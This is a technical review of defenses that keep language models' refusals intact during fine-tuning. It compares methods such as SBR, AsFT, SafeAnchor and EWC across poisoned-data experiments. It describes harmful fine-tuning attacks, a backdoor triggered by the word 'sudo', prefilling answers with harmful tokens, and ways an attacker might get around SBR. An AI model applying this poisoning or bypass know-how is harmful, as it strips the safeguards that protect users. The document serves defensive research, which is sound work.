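Lu and colleagues call their method Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). The bottleneck is the final hidden state, which everything the model computes has to pass through before it affects the choice of the next token. Before fine-tuning, the developer runs the reference model on K harmful requests, such as "How to steal a car without getting caught?", and saves the final hidden state h₀(x) at the last token of each. During fine-tuning, the model rereads the same requests at every step, and the penalty is

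(1/K) Σ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The developer doesn't have to write any refusals, because the saved states encode how the reference model would begin its answer. The main experiments use eight requests, drawn at random from a pool of 24, and a strength λ of 50. Eight saved states take about 64 kilobytes at two bytes per number, and the extra passes increase training compute by 7%.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for 20 passes over poisoned data. Each dataset had 1,000 examples (700 for general instructions), and 10% of them were harmful requests with compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Their harmful score (HS) is the percentage of the model's answers that the BeaverTails moderation model classifies as harmful, measured on 1,000 unseen harmful requests.

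They compared SBR with four other defenses. Lisa limits how far the weights move during fine-tuning, and DeepAlign keeps the probabilities of the first few output tokens close to the reference model's. Booster and Vaccine instead change the earlier safety training to make the model harder to corrupt later. Booster weakens the effect of harmful gradients, and Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) trains the model to stay safe when its hidden states are perturbed. The table gives averages over four tasks: movie-review sentiment, news topics, grade-school math and general instructions.

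| Method | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2 |

SBR was by far the safest method. It scored within a point of plain fine-tuning on the first three tasks and two points higher on general instructions, though that test had only 105 prompts.

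The protection also held up under stronger attacks. With 30% of the movie-review data poisoned, the harmful score was 7.3 on Llama, 6.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3 on Gemma 1.1 7B, compared with more than 70 for plain fine-tuning on each. SBR remained safe through a run of 50 training passes, while the harmful score for several earlier defenses rose above 30 within the first ten. Lu and colleagues found that anchor strengths of 5 or below were too weak, and that a strength of 200 reduced accuracy on movie reviews by 1.7 points.

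All of these tests used poisoned data, so they don't show how well SBR preserves refusals when the new data is harmless. Lu and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, so the model may refuse harmless questions that look dangerous, even though its good score on general instructions suggests that it still answers ordinary ones.

### Why earlier layers did not work

Lu and colleagues tested whether the last layer matters by moving the same penalty to other layers, one at a time, and fine-tuning on the poisoned movie reviews. With the anchor at layer 2, the harmful score was 76.8, higher than the 67.8 with no anchor. The score fell gradually as the anchor moved deeper, but was still 55.9 at layer 30. At layer 32, the last one, it dropped to 5.8.

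Their explanation is that the layers after the anchor, which the penalty doesn't constrain, can still learn to turn a refusal into an answer. A deeper anchor leaves fewer layers that can do this, which fits the gradual decline.

It is more surprising that the last two layers were enough to undo an anchor at layer 30. This may be partly because SBR anchors only the last token, which in layers 31 and 32 can still attend to earlier prompt tokens that the penalty doesn't cover. Anchoring every token at layer 30 would remove this weakness, but Lu and colleagues didn't try it.

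Penalty strength may also explain some of the gap. Hidden states are usually much smaller in magnitude in early layers than in late ones, so the same λ can be a weaker penalty in early layers. Lu and colleagues don't report tuning λ separately for each layer.

Other experiments also suggest that the last layer is a good place to control refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested four models that normally refused 92 to 99% of harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction from only the final layer eliminated refusal. The study also fine-tuned the models on small harmful datasets and measured which layers' weights changed. When the dose of harmful data rose from 50 to 100, the changes shifted toward later layers in all four models, so an anchor on an early layer would miss more of the damage as the attack grew.

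But the last layers may control how a model words its refusals more than whether it recognizes harm. In Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed directions associated with refusing harmful requests at three depths. Removing them at layer 9 barely changed how often the model complied. Removing them at layer 20 or layer 31 changed it more, and at layer 31 the remaining refusals also changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that something is dangerous. A final-layer anchor might therefore preserve the wording of a refusal while the earlier layers' representation of harm changes. That could matter to a developer who also reads those earlier layers to detect harmful requests, though not to one who only needs the model to refuse.

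### What the last state controls

SBR's guarantee is narrower than the results suggest. A model's probability of giving a whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

p(y₁, y₂, y₃, … | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The final hidden state at the last prompt token determines only the first factor, the probabilities of the first response token. SBR freezes the unembedding matrix, so if the penalty is zero, these probabilities exactly match the reference model's. Full fine-tuning could change that matrix, and then they could differ even at zero penalty.

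The second factor depends on the hidden state at the first token of the answer, which SBR doesn't anchor. Suppose the reference model begins its answer to a harmful request with "I" 95% of the time and follows it with "cannot" 99% of the time, so it gives this refusal 94% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of "cannot" after "I" to 10% and makes "can" the usual continuation, the model gives this refusal only 9.5% of the time, but SBR's penalty is still zero.

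In practice this didn't happen much. The moderation model judged whole answers, not first tokens, and found few harmful ones. This is probably because fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token from the actual preceding tokens in the training example. Most of the harmful examples presumably go straight into the content, so they mainly train the model to continue compliant openings and barely change how it continues a refusal. As long as the anchor preserves the opening of a refusal, the model completes the rest much as it did before fine-tuning.

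If this is right, an attacker could get around SBR with harmful answers that start like refusals and then comply. Someone who can write the first few words of the model's answer could also skip the anchored position. Lu and colleagues tested neither case and acknowledge that SBR doesn't directly address jailbreaks.

One experiment tested a hidden trigger, the word "sudo". In the poisoned part of the data, half the harmful requests were paired with refusals, and the other half ended with the trigger and were paired with compliant answers. After plain fine-tuning, the harmful score was 3.2 without the trigger and 65.7 with it. SBR lowered the score with the trigger to 4.7, although none of the 24 possible anchor prompts contains it. So the protection extends to prompts that end quite differently from the anchored ones, even though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

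### Too many weights to constrain?

Lu and colleagues argue that other defenses fail because a large model has so many weights that many different settings produce the same behavior. If a penalty blocks some routes to a harmful model, the optimizer finds others.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between the old and new weights. Between step 60 and step 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Training on a harmless task without the penalty moved the weights more than twice as far. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a penalty on drift in hidden states across all layers. The harmful score rose from 12 to 59, while the average drift stayed near 35, again less than the drift from harmless training.

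A third experiment looked at directions in weight space. Lu and colleagues used a rank-1 version of LoRA, in which the change to each weight matrix is

ΔW = BAᵀ

Here A and B are vectors. A was drawn at random and frozen, so the model could learn only B. All eight random draws produced a harmful model, with scores above 65, and the resulting weight changes were almost perpendicular to each other. A defense is therefore unlikely to work by finding and blocking a few harmful directions. The proof shows only that a random A almost always allows some small step that lowers the loss on harmful data, not that the model will end up harmful.

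These experiments show convincingly that how far a model has moved in total is a poor measure of its safety, but they are weaker evidence against feature anchors that cover many layers. The penalty on hidden states covered all layers, presumably including the last, so later layers could not have undone it. Its strength was only 0.5, while SBR's was 50. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the penalties may average over different numbers of layers and tokens, but SBR also fails when its penalty is too weak. The training data was also entirely harmful rather than 10% harmful. A stronger penalty on all layers, computed on harmful prompts, might have worked.

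*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also supports the idea of redundancy. It reports that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviors to less influential parts of the weight space rather than erasing them. Constraints on weights can still help. *AsFT* (2026) takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and an unaligned one, and penalizes updates perpendicular to it. This reduced harmful behavior by up to 7.6%, a small gain next to SBR's. The two findings are compatible because AsFT discourages every direction except one instead of trying to list the bad ones.

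If the redundancy argument is taken literally, SBR should fail too. LoRA at the rank Lu and colleagues used trains about 42 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B, while eight anchored states contain only 32,768 numbers. Nearly all directions in weight space therefore leave the penalty unchanged to first order, and some of them must make the model comply with harmful requests that aren't in the anchor set. Training didn't move the weights in those directions, even in 50 passes. An explanation of SBR's success has to include why training affects anchored and unanchored requests together.

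### Why one prompt was enough

Even with one anchor prompt rather than eight, SBR reduced the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues repeated this with three random draws of anchors, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

They attribute this to harmful requests clustering in the last layer. They took "How to make a homemade bomb?" as the anchor and measured the mean squared distance from its final hidden state to those of other prompts. The distance averaged about 2.5 for 100 unseen harmful requests and 6.8 for 100 harmless prompts. If all harmful requests lie close together, anchoring one should also keep the representations of the others from shifting, while those of harmless prompts are far enough away to change freely.

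The harmless prompts in this comparison were all movie reviews for the model to classify, so they differ from the anchor in format and subject as well as in harmfulness. A harmless question like "How to make a homemade pizza?" might be closer to the anchor than some of the harmful requests are. The measurement therefore shows that harmful questions resemble each other more than they resemble movie reviews, but it doesn't show that the cluster is specific to harm.

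Distance between hidden states also can't explain the generalization by itself, because the generalization depends on how those states respond to a change in the weights. Zhang et al. (2026) provide more direct evidence on this in *Safety at One Shot*. They restored the refusals of five fine-tuned models by training on a single safety example, regardless of how many harmful examples the models had been fine-tuned on. They attribute this to the low rank of the safety gradient, meaning that the updates that improve safety lie mostly along a few directions in weight space. The same structure would explain SBR. If poisoned data weakens most refusals by moving the weights along those few directions, then a penalty on one anchored request is enough to detect and oppose the change. This is an inference, since nobody has measured the gradients of SBR's penalty on different anchor prompts.

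Lu and colleagues also think SBR doesn't hurt performance on the new task because the directions involved in refusal are nearly perpendicular to those involved in ordinary reasoning. But in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe et al. (2026) found that, in five Llama and Qwen models, the subspaces that amplified safe behavior also amplified useful behavior, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. A simpler explanation for SBR's good task scores is that eight hidden states constrain the model very little, whether or not safety has its own directions.

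### Why the image experiments disagreed

The image experiments, which tested the feature anchor LDIFS, differ from SBR's in almost every respect.

| | SBR | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP's image encoder |
| Training data | Task data, 10% harmful | Harmless images |
| Anchor inputs | Separate harmful requests | The training images |
| Outcome | Share of harmful answers | Accuracy of new classifiers on other tasks |
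| Layers compared | One layer at a time | Last layer alone against five depths |

The results are logically compatible. Lu and colleagues showed that anchoring the last layer works better than anchoring any other single layer, and Mukhoti and colleagues showed that anchoring the last layer and four earlier points works better than anchoring the last layer alone. Neither team ran the other's comparison. SBR might do better still with several layers, although there is little room for improvement on its own tests.

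The anchor inputs probably explain most of the difference. SBR computes its penalty on the kind of prompt it is meant to protect, so the earlier layers matter little as long as the final state is right. LDIFS computes its penalty on one kind of image, such as satellite photographs, but has to protect others, such as traffic signs, so the earlier layers matter too.

The outcome measure may matter too. To refuse, the model must give a high score to one of a few opening words, and one hidden state determines those scores. The image classifiers have to distinguish dozens of kinds of object by their features, so small distortions in many directions can hurt them.

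If this reading is right, a developer who has harmful prompts to anchor on can use the last layer alone, but a developer who has only the downstream data should anchor layers at several depths. Running SBR's penalty on the downstream data, first at the last layer and then at several, would test this, but nobody has yet reported that experiment.

### Harmless data and the damage that defenses can do

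*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) tested fine-tuning on harmless data, which SBR's tests left out. Its method, SAFT, is unrelated to SBR despite the similar name. The study fine-tuned safety-trained models on code, finance and medical data, then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare their hidden states with the reference model's. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another, and a value of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

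The damage appeared within the first 50 to 250 steps. It was concentrated in layers 28 to 32 for code and finance data, and in layers 18 to 22 for medical data. Yet the average CKA stayed above 0.988, so the hidden states as a whole had hardly changed. The study concludes that the failure is in the model's outputs rather than its representations. That may go too far, because refusal can depend on a few directions out of thousands, and a large change along those few would barely affect an average over all of them.

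SAFT has two parts. The first searches at each step for the small disturbance that pushes the model's output probabilities furthest from the reference model's, then trains the model to resist that disturbance. The second, RepAnchor, applies a squared-error feature anchor to the most vulnerable layers, with a larger penalty on layers whose CKA has fallen more. The table compares attack success rates under SAFT and other defenses. SAP disturbs the hidden states during fine-tuning along directions that a learned probe identifies as critical to safety, and RepNoise tries to reduce the model's representations of harmful content to noise.

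| Method | Medical data | Finance data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| RepNoise | 10% | 88.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| SAFT with RepAnchor | 4% | 2% |

SAFT with RepAnchor answered slightly fewer harmful requests than the model before fine-tuning, which answered 4.5% of them. It also scored 78% on a coding test, compared with 72% after plain fine-tuning. These figures are for the two parts together, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from the feature anchor.

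SAP and RepNoise each made the model safer on one dataset and less safe on the other. The study's explanation for SAP is that its probe learns from harmful examples and never activates on harmless data, so the disturbances have no useful direction. SAP's own paper, *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), reports instead that the method consistently preserves safety during harmless fine-tuning.

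Vaccine's result is the most striking, and there is a specific reason to doubt that it applies to the original method. Huang and colleagues change only the safety training. For each batch of safety examples, they compute the gradient gₗ of the safety loss with respect to each layer's attention output. They then add the disturbance

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖

where g joins the gradients from all layers and ρ sets the size. This is roughly the small change in the hidden states that damages the model's safe answers most. Training the model to answer safely despite it should make those answers less sensitive to later changes. The customer's fine-tuning then proceeds as usual. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which builds on Vaccine, describes the disturbance in the same way.

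*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, however, describes Vaccine as disturbing the hidden states along the gradient of the task loss, and argues that without harmful examples this pushes them toward harmful behavior. That sounds like a procedure applied during downstream fine-tuning, whereas Vaccine is applied before it. In the original experiments on Llama 2 7B, Vaccine slightly reduced the harmful score after fine-tuning on clean movie reviews, to 42.4 from 48.6 with ordinary safety training. The corresponding scores were 48.2 and 55.2 with 10% poisoned data, and 56.6 and 60.0 with 20%.

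Vaccine's benefit is therefore modest even in the original paper's tests, and Lu and colleagues found a similar gain of about eight points. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with Vaccine, reports that defenses of this kind are fragile and that a model can still learn harmful behavior within a few fine-tuning steps. But a small benefit is very different from an attack success rate of 99%, so that figure is better evidence against disturbing hidden states along the task gradient than against Vaccine as published. It is also weak evidence about feature anchors, which penalize changes in the hidden states instead of introducing them.

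## Do penalties on important parameters protect safety?

Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) has to rerun harmful requests at every training step. A parameter-importance penalty such as EWC avoids this because the developer estimates how much refusals depend on each weight only once, before downstream fine-tuning. The experiment in which a model became harmful while its weights moved very little used a penalty that treated all weights alike, so it doesn't rule out that a parameter-importance penalty could protect safety.

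### When can a weight penalty work?

For the penalty to protect refusals, they must depend on some weights, or combinations of weights, much more than on others. If they depended equally on all weights, the penalty would only slow learning in general. The model must also be able to learn the new task without changing the weights that matter most for refusals. Otherwise, the penalty's strength, λ, only sets how much of one ability to give up for the other. Scholz and colleagues saw both cases in their translation experiment, where EWC preserved nearly all of the model's general ability but almost none of its control over formality.

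Safety probably does not meet the second condition. Ponkshe et al. found that the directions in weight space that amplify safe behavior also amplify useful behavior, so protecting those directions may hinder learning.

A developer can estimate each parameter's importance from safety data by collecting harmful requests paired with refusals, and perhaps harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and computing EWC's Fᵢ on these pairs. These values describe only the reference model, so they have to stay roughly accurate as fine-tuning changes the weights.

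### Importance under LoRA

LoRA makes importance harder to estimate because the weights it trains did not exist during safety training. It adds the product AB of two thin matrices, A and B, to an original weight matrix W, and one of the two starts at zero so that the model is unchanged at first. A developer could estimate importance for A and B separately, but Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* that the resulting penalty generally differs from a penalty on AB.

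To see why, suppose a single weight with importance F changes by a × b, where a starts at 0 and b starts at 1. By the chain rule, a has importance b²F, which is initially F, and b has importance a²F, which is initially zero.

| New (a, b) | Change in the weight | Penalty on the product | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | F | F |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 9F | F |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | F |

The separate penalties miss most of the large change in the second row, and in the third they penalize a model that has not changed.

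Zheng and colleagues' method, EWC-LoRA, instead estimates an importance for every entry of the full original matrix W and penalizes the entries of AB, which is the change in W. This also suits safety training, because W exists before LoRA training starts, so a developer can measure beforehand how much refusals depend on each of its weights. However, the method needs more memory, because it stores an importance value for every entry of W rather than only for the few weights that LoRA trains.

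Zheng and colleagues compared these options on an image classifier that learned ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn. Retention measures how much of its best accuracy on old tasks the model keeps, and learning compares its accuracy on each new task with that of a model trained only on that task.

| Importance estimated for | Final accuracy | Retention | Learning | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
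| Nothing (plain LoRA) | 83.0% | 87.6% | 98.9% | 0 GB |
| Original weights, once, before the first task | 83.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% | 1 GB |
| A and B separately | 86.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% | 4 GB |
| The full change AB, after each task | 87.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 6 GB |

In the second row, importance was estimated once, at the start, as a developer would do for safety. But the weak result is little evidence about safety, because those values came from data the model had not yet learned, while a safety-trained model has already learned to refuse.

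The evidence for language models is more limited. On text classification with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for O-LoRA, which keeps each task's update at right angles to earlier ones. The comparison did not include plain LoRA, and none of the experiments tested refusals.

### What does EWC hold fixed?

In November 2026, Wiest derived EWC from a different starting point. First choose some quantity that should stay the same on each old example. If gᵢ is the gradient of that quantity on example i, a small weight change δ alters it by about gᵢᵀδ. Penalizing the squared change over N examples gives

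(λ/2N) Σᵢ (gᵢᵀδ)²

If the chosen quantity is the loss on each example, this is EWC with the full empirical Fisher matrix, including its off-diagonal entries. For safety data, the loss is the negative log-probability of one particular written refusal. The penalty therefore discourages raising or lowering the probability of that text, even if the model would still refuse in other words.

A developer could instead preserve a different quantity, and the refuse-minus-comply score would be a natural choice in the earlier toy model. The score's gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident, so preserving it would protect the confident refusals that EWC with the empirical Fisher almost ignores. Wiest did not test refusals.

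Wiest's own correction, IEWC, keeps the loss but divides each example's contribution to importance by the squared size of its loss gradient at the model's output. Confident and uncertain examples then count about equally, though the small constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero still suppresses the most confident ones. In a small classifier trained with 5% of its labels wrong, the mislabeled examples accounted for 78% of EWC's total importance but only 5% of IEWC's. A few mislabeled or unusual refusals in a safety set could distort EWC in the same way.

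On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of 200 kinds of object, EWC raised final accuracy from 28.1% to 64.2%, and IEWC reached 66.2%. Neither helped when Qwen2.5-3B learned three language tasks with LoRA. Plain training and EWC both scored 57.0% and IEWC 56.9%, while training on all the tasks together scored 63.9%. In an earlier language experiment, EWC had gained about two points over plain training, but Wiest had chosen the settings using the same scores reported as results. The gain disappeared in the stricter test, where Wiest chose the settings on separate data and replaced one of the tasks.

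### AlignGuard-LoRA

The first of three safety methods built on these ideas splits the LoRA update in two. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, call it AlignGuard-LoRA. They compute a Fisher matrix F, take the directions along which it is largest, and build a projection P onto them. The part of the update inside these directions, P(AB), is supposed to affect safety, and the remainder is supposed to carry the new task. The training objective is

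task loss + λ_A ‖F^½ P(AB)‖² + λ_T ‖H^½ (AB − P(AB))‖² + λ_C × overlap

The second term penalizes the safety part most heavily along its most sensitive directions. The third term keeps the task part stable and can be weighted by H. The overlap term discourages the two parts from changing the same weights or having a similar overall shape.

The weak point is F, which Das and colleagues define using the loss on the new task. Its largest directions are those to which the new task is most sensitive, and the formula does not link them to refusals. To test for a link, the team projected LoRA updates onto these directions and found that even small components reduced refusals. If that finding holds, the directions matter to both the new task and safety, and a weight penalty should work worst in that case.

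Das and colleagues measured refusals with DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. They report that their method loses up to 50% less safety than ordinary fine-tuning and scores close to full fine-tuning on tasks. They tested one model, which they call Llama 3 (7B), although Meta's smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters. Their main ablation, which adds the components one at a time, measures task accuracy, not refusals. The harmless prompts are mostly trivia and school questions, so they would not show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests that look dangerous.

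Das and colleagues also claim that the method reduces general forgetting, partly because a curve predicting the forgetting fits better. On scientific papers, the curve's error fell from 0.48 to 0.31. But the error measures how predictable the forgetting is, and a model can forget a lot in a predictable way. Overall, AlignGuard-LoRA provides little evidence that Fisher information can locate safety in the weights.

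### AsFT and the alignment direction

*AsFT* penalizes weight changes perpendicular to the alignment direction d, the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its unaligned base model. This avoids estimating importance from examples. Many developers publish both models, so finding d takes only a subtraction.

The team justified this by moving models in different directions until they became unsafe. Llama 2 could be moved 13 times as far along d as along the direction produced by harmful fine-tuning before becoming unsafe. The ratio was 44 for Qwen2 and 67 for Gemma 2. The team calls this shape a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and thin in others.

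They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data.

| Task | Harmful score: plain → AsFT | Task score: plain → AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 48.0% → 6.0% | 94.5% → 93.3% |
| News topics | 17.6% → 4.0% | 84.3% → 84.3% |
| Grade-school math | 56.0% → 14.4% | 23.8% → 26.0% |
| General instructions | 20.4% → 3.2% | 49.8% → 58.9% |

AsFT lowered the average harmful score from 35.5% to 6.9%. The study's abstract reports a reduction of only 7.6%, which matches AsFT's advantage over Safe LoRA, a method that projects the weights after training. On news topics, AsFT also lowered Llama 3 8B's harmful score from 73.6% to 15.2%. Any λ between 0.1 and 10 worked reasonably well, so the method does not need careful tuning.

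These results show that AsFT resists poisoned data, but not that the alignment direction is the reason. A LoRA update has millions of weights, and AsFT leaves only one direction among them unpenalized, so it is almost the same as penalizing the total size of the update. An ablation that penalized only movement along d left the harmful score high, which the team takes as evidence for their choice of direction. But penalizing one direction out of millions restricts training very little, whichever direction it is. A better control would penalize the whole update equally, or leave a random direction free instead of d. The nearest comparison is with Lisa, which also limits how far the weights move. Its better version averaged 10.8%.

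The team also found that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost perpendicular to d, with an average cosine of 0.0006. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The team published a cosine for random directions but none for harmless fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot show that the angle is specific to harmful fine-tuning.

There is little evidence on how well AsFT works when the fine-tuning data is harmless. The main test without poisoned data used news topics, where plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of only 2.4% and AsFT lowered it to 1.6%. If the base weights are unavailable, the AsFT paper proposes finding harmful directions from harmful examples instead. That version averaged 9.0% in a test where plain fine-tuning averaged 14.8% and standard AsFT averaged 3.2%.

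### SafeAnchor

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) estimates which directions matter from actual safety examples, and its tests use harmless data. (This is a different team from the Guo and colleagues who studied Alpaca.) The method starts with 500 prompts and answers, a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. In each layer, it uses these answers to compute the empirical Fisher matrix of the LoRA weights, including the off-diagonal entries that EWC discards. It then protects enough of the matrix's main directions to cover 90% of the total. On average that was about eight directions, in a space that has 131,072 dimensions for one type of weight matrix.

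During fine-tuning, SafeAnchor removes the part of the task gradient g that lies along the protected directions. With these directions as the columns of V, the gradient becomes

g − VVᵀg

If the only protected direction is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (3, 4), training uses (0, 4). This is stricter than a penalty, which would allow movement along (1, 0) but add to the loss. A relaxed version restores part of the removed gradient in layers where the total importance is low.

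The full SafeAnchor method also has an output KL anchor on the safety prompts. After each domain, it re-estimates the protected directions and replays safety examples if refusals have fallen by more than 5%, so it needs safety data throughout training. An ablation on Llama 2 7B measures each part's contribution after fine-tuning on medical, legal and coding data in turn.

| Version | Safety score | Task score |
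|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and output KL | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full method, with replay | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full method, directions never updated | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Most of the protection comes from the projection. Strict projection also lowered the task score by 4.4 points, although it blocked only about eight directions per layer. The new tasks evidently relied heavily on those directions, which is consistent with Ponkshe et al.'s view that safety and usefulness overlap in the weights. Relaxing the projection made the model both safer and better at its tasks. The safety gain is odd, because relaxing the projection allows more movement along the protected directions, and Guo, Wu and Yiu don't explain it.

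LoRA starts one of its two matrices at zero and the other with random values, so the first estimate of the protected directions depends on those random values. SafeAnchor's published algorithm initializes new LoRA matrices for each domain but doesn't specify how directions found with the old matrices carry over. Yet the directions before and after each domain had an average cosine of 0.87 to 0.91, which would be surprising if the random values had changed. The experiments also used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. This can turn a projected gradient partly back toward the protected directions, so the protection is less strict than in the formula.

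The empirical Fisher gives more weight to examples the model fits badly, so the eight directions could also reflect a few unusual answers instead of refusals in general. Two results provide some evidence against this. Importance computed from a random sample of training data spread almost evenly over many directions, and SafeAnchor still scored 83.1 with only 100 safety examples.

### Erosion over successive domains

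SafeAnchor deserves to be taken seriously mainly because it tests repeated fine-tuning, which most safety studies leave out. The main experiment used three domains, each with 5,000 examples and three training passes, and a longer experiment added finance and science. SafeGrad, one of the baselines, removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient.

| Method | Start | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
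|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Testing after a single round of fine-tuning would have made the defenses look much more alike. SafeAnchor led SafeGrad by 5.7 points after the medical data and by 27.3 after five domains. SafeAnchor still lost about two points per domain, so it slows the erosion but doesn't stop it. The order of the first three domains hardly mattered. Across all six orders, plain LoRA ended between 40.5 and 44.9 and SafeAnchor between 83.9 and 85.2. On Mistral 7B, the score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 after three domains with plain LoRA, but only to 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

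The safety score needs careful reading because the published results don't break it down into its parts. It averages the refusal rate on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and freedom from social bias on BBQ. Plain LoRA's drop from 91.4 to 43.6 means the three parts lost a total of 143 points. Refusals can account for at most 100 of these, so the truthfulness and bias scores must have lost at least 43 points together. Fine-tuning on harmless medical, legal and coding data would not obviously do that much damage.

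Two separate tests do support the claim about refusals. The first, run after fine-tuning on the third domain, added optimized strings of characters to harmful requests. The model trained with SafeAnchor still refused 78.4% of them, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% for plain LoRA. The attack used only 20 optimization steps instead of the usual 500, so a full attack would presumably succeed more often. On the second test, WildGuard, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, SafeAnchor scored 81.3, SafeGrad 62.4 and plain LoRA 38.7.

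The seven baselines also limit the conclusion. They were plain LoRA, EWC, O-LoRA, Safe LoRA, Vaccine, SafeGrad and mixed-in safety examples. EWC's score of 52.1 looks poor, but Guo, Wu and Yiu don't specify whether they estimated its importance values from safety examples or from domain data. If they used domain data, EWC was protecting medical and legal skills. None of the baselines was a feature anchor or an output KL anchor used alone, so the experiment cannot show whether protecting weights works better than protecting hidden states or outputs.

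### The limits of a local estimate

Weight penalties have practical advantages. AsFT needs no safety examples, and EWC needs them only before training starts, so customers never have to handle them. SafeAnchor lacks this advantage, but it takes only about 1.3 times as long as plain LoRA.

Importance measured at the reference weights becomes less accurate as training changes the model. When Guo, Wu and Yiu stopped updating the protected directions between domains, the final safety score fell by 5.1 points. Each update requires safety examples, and the new estimate comes from a model that has already lost some of its safety training. Zheng and colleagues also name the declining accuracy of importance estimates over long task sequences as a main limitation of their method.

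Safety may also fail too abruptly for a local estimate to predict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Peng and colleagues that a model stays safe throughout a region around its original weights, then suddenly becomes unsafe at the edge. EWC assumes that damage grows smoothly with the square of the weight change. Near the middle of a flat region, the slopes it relies on give little information about the distance to the edge. AsFT's team measured that distance directly by moving the weights until the model became unsafe, but they could sample only 20 directions.

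The effect of a weight change also depends on the hidden state the weight acts on. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining either weights or hidden states alone is not enough, and presents a method that constrains both together.

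## Does holding the output probabilities in place protect safety?

Weight penalties protect refusals indirectly, through an estimate of which weights produce them. A model refuses because its next-token probabilities favor a refusal, and an output anchor directly penalizes changes to those probabilities. Many combinations of weights and hidden states give the same probabilities, so fine-tuning can still change the weights and hidden states without incurring the penalty.

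The plain version computes the KL divergence between the two models over the whole vocabulary, at every token of the answer. For a 200-token answer from Llama 3.1, that is about 25.6 million probabilities, nearly all irrelevant to safety. If the anchor prompts are the downstream data, the model also has to change many of those probabilities to learn its task. Several methods therefore hold fewer probabilities in place, covering either only the first few positions of the answer or only a few tokens of the vocabulary.

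### The first few words of an answer

The case for holding the first few positions in place comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argues that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%, presumably because the base model had learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow such a phrase.

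The same technique works in reverse. When the safety-trained model's answers began with five tokens of a harmful response, 42.1% of the answers were harmful.

Fine-tuning changes these opening words most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study, its probabilities differed most from the original model's at the first few tokens. The original model had given the compliant openings in the data very low probability, so the gradients there were large. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

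Harmless data can have a milder form of the same effect. Safety-trained models often begin with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while examples in a typical task dataset start with the answer. Training the model out of its usual opening also produces large gradients at the first positions, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these disturb its refusals too. On a summarization dataset, nearly all the damage came in the first ten steps, when the ASR reached 22.1%. After more than 600 steps, it was only 25.5%.

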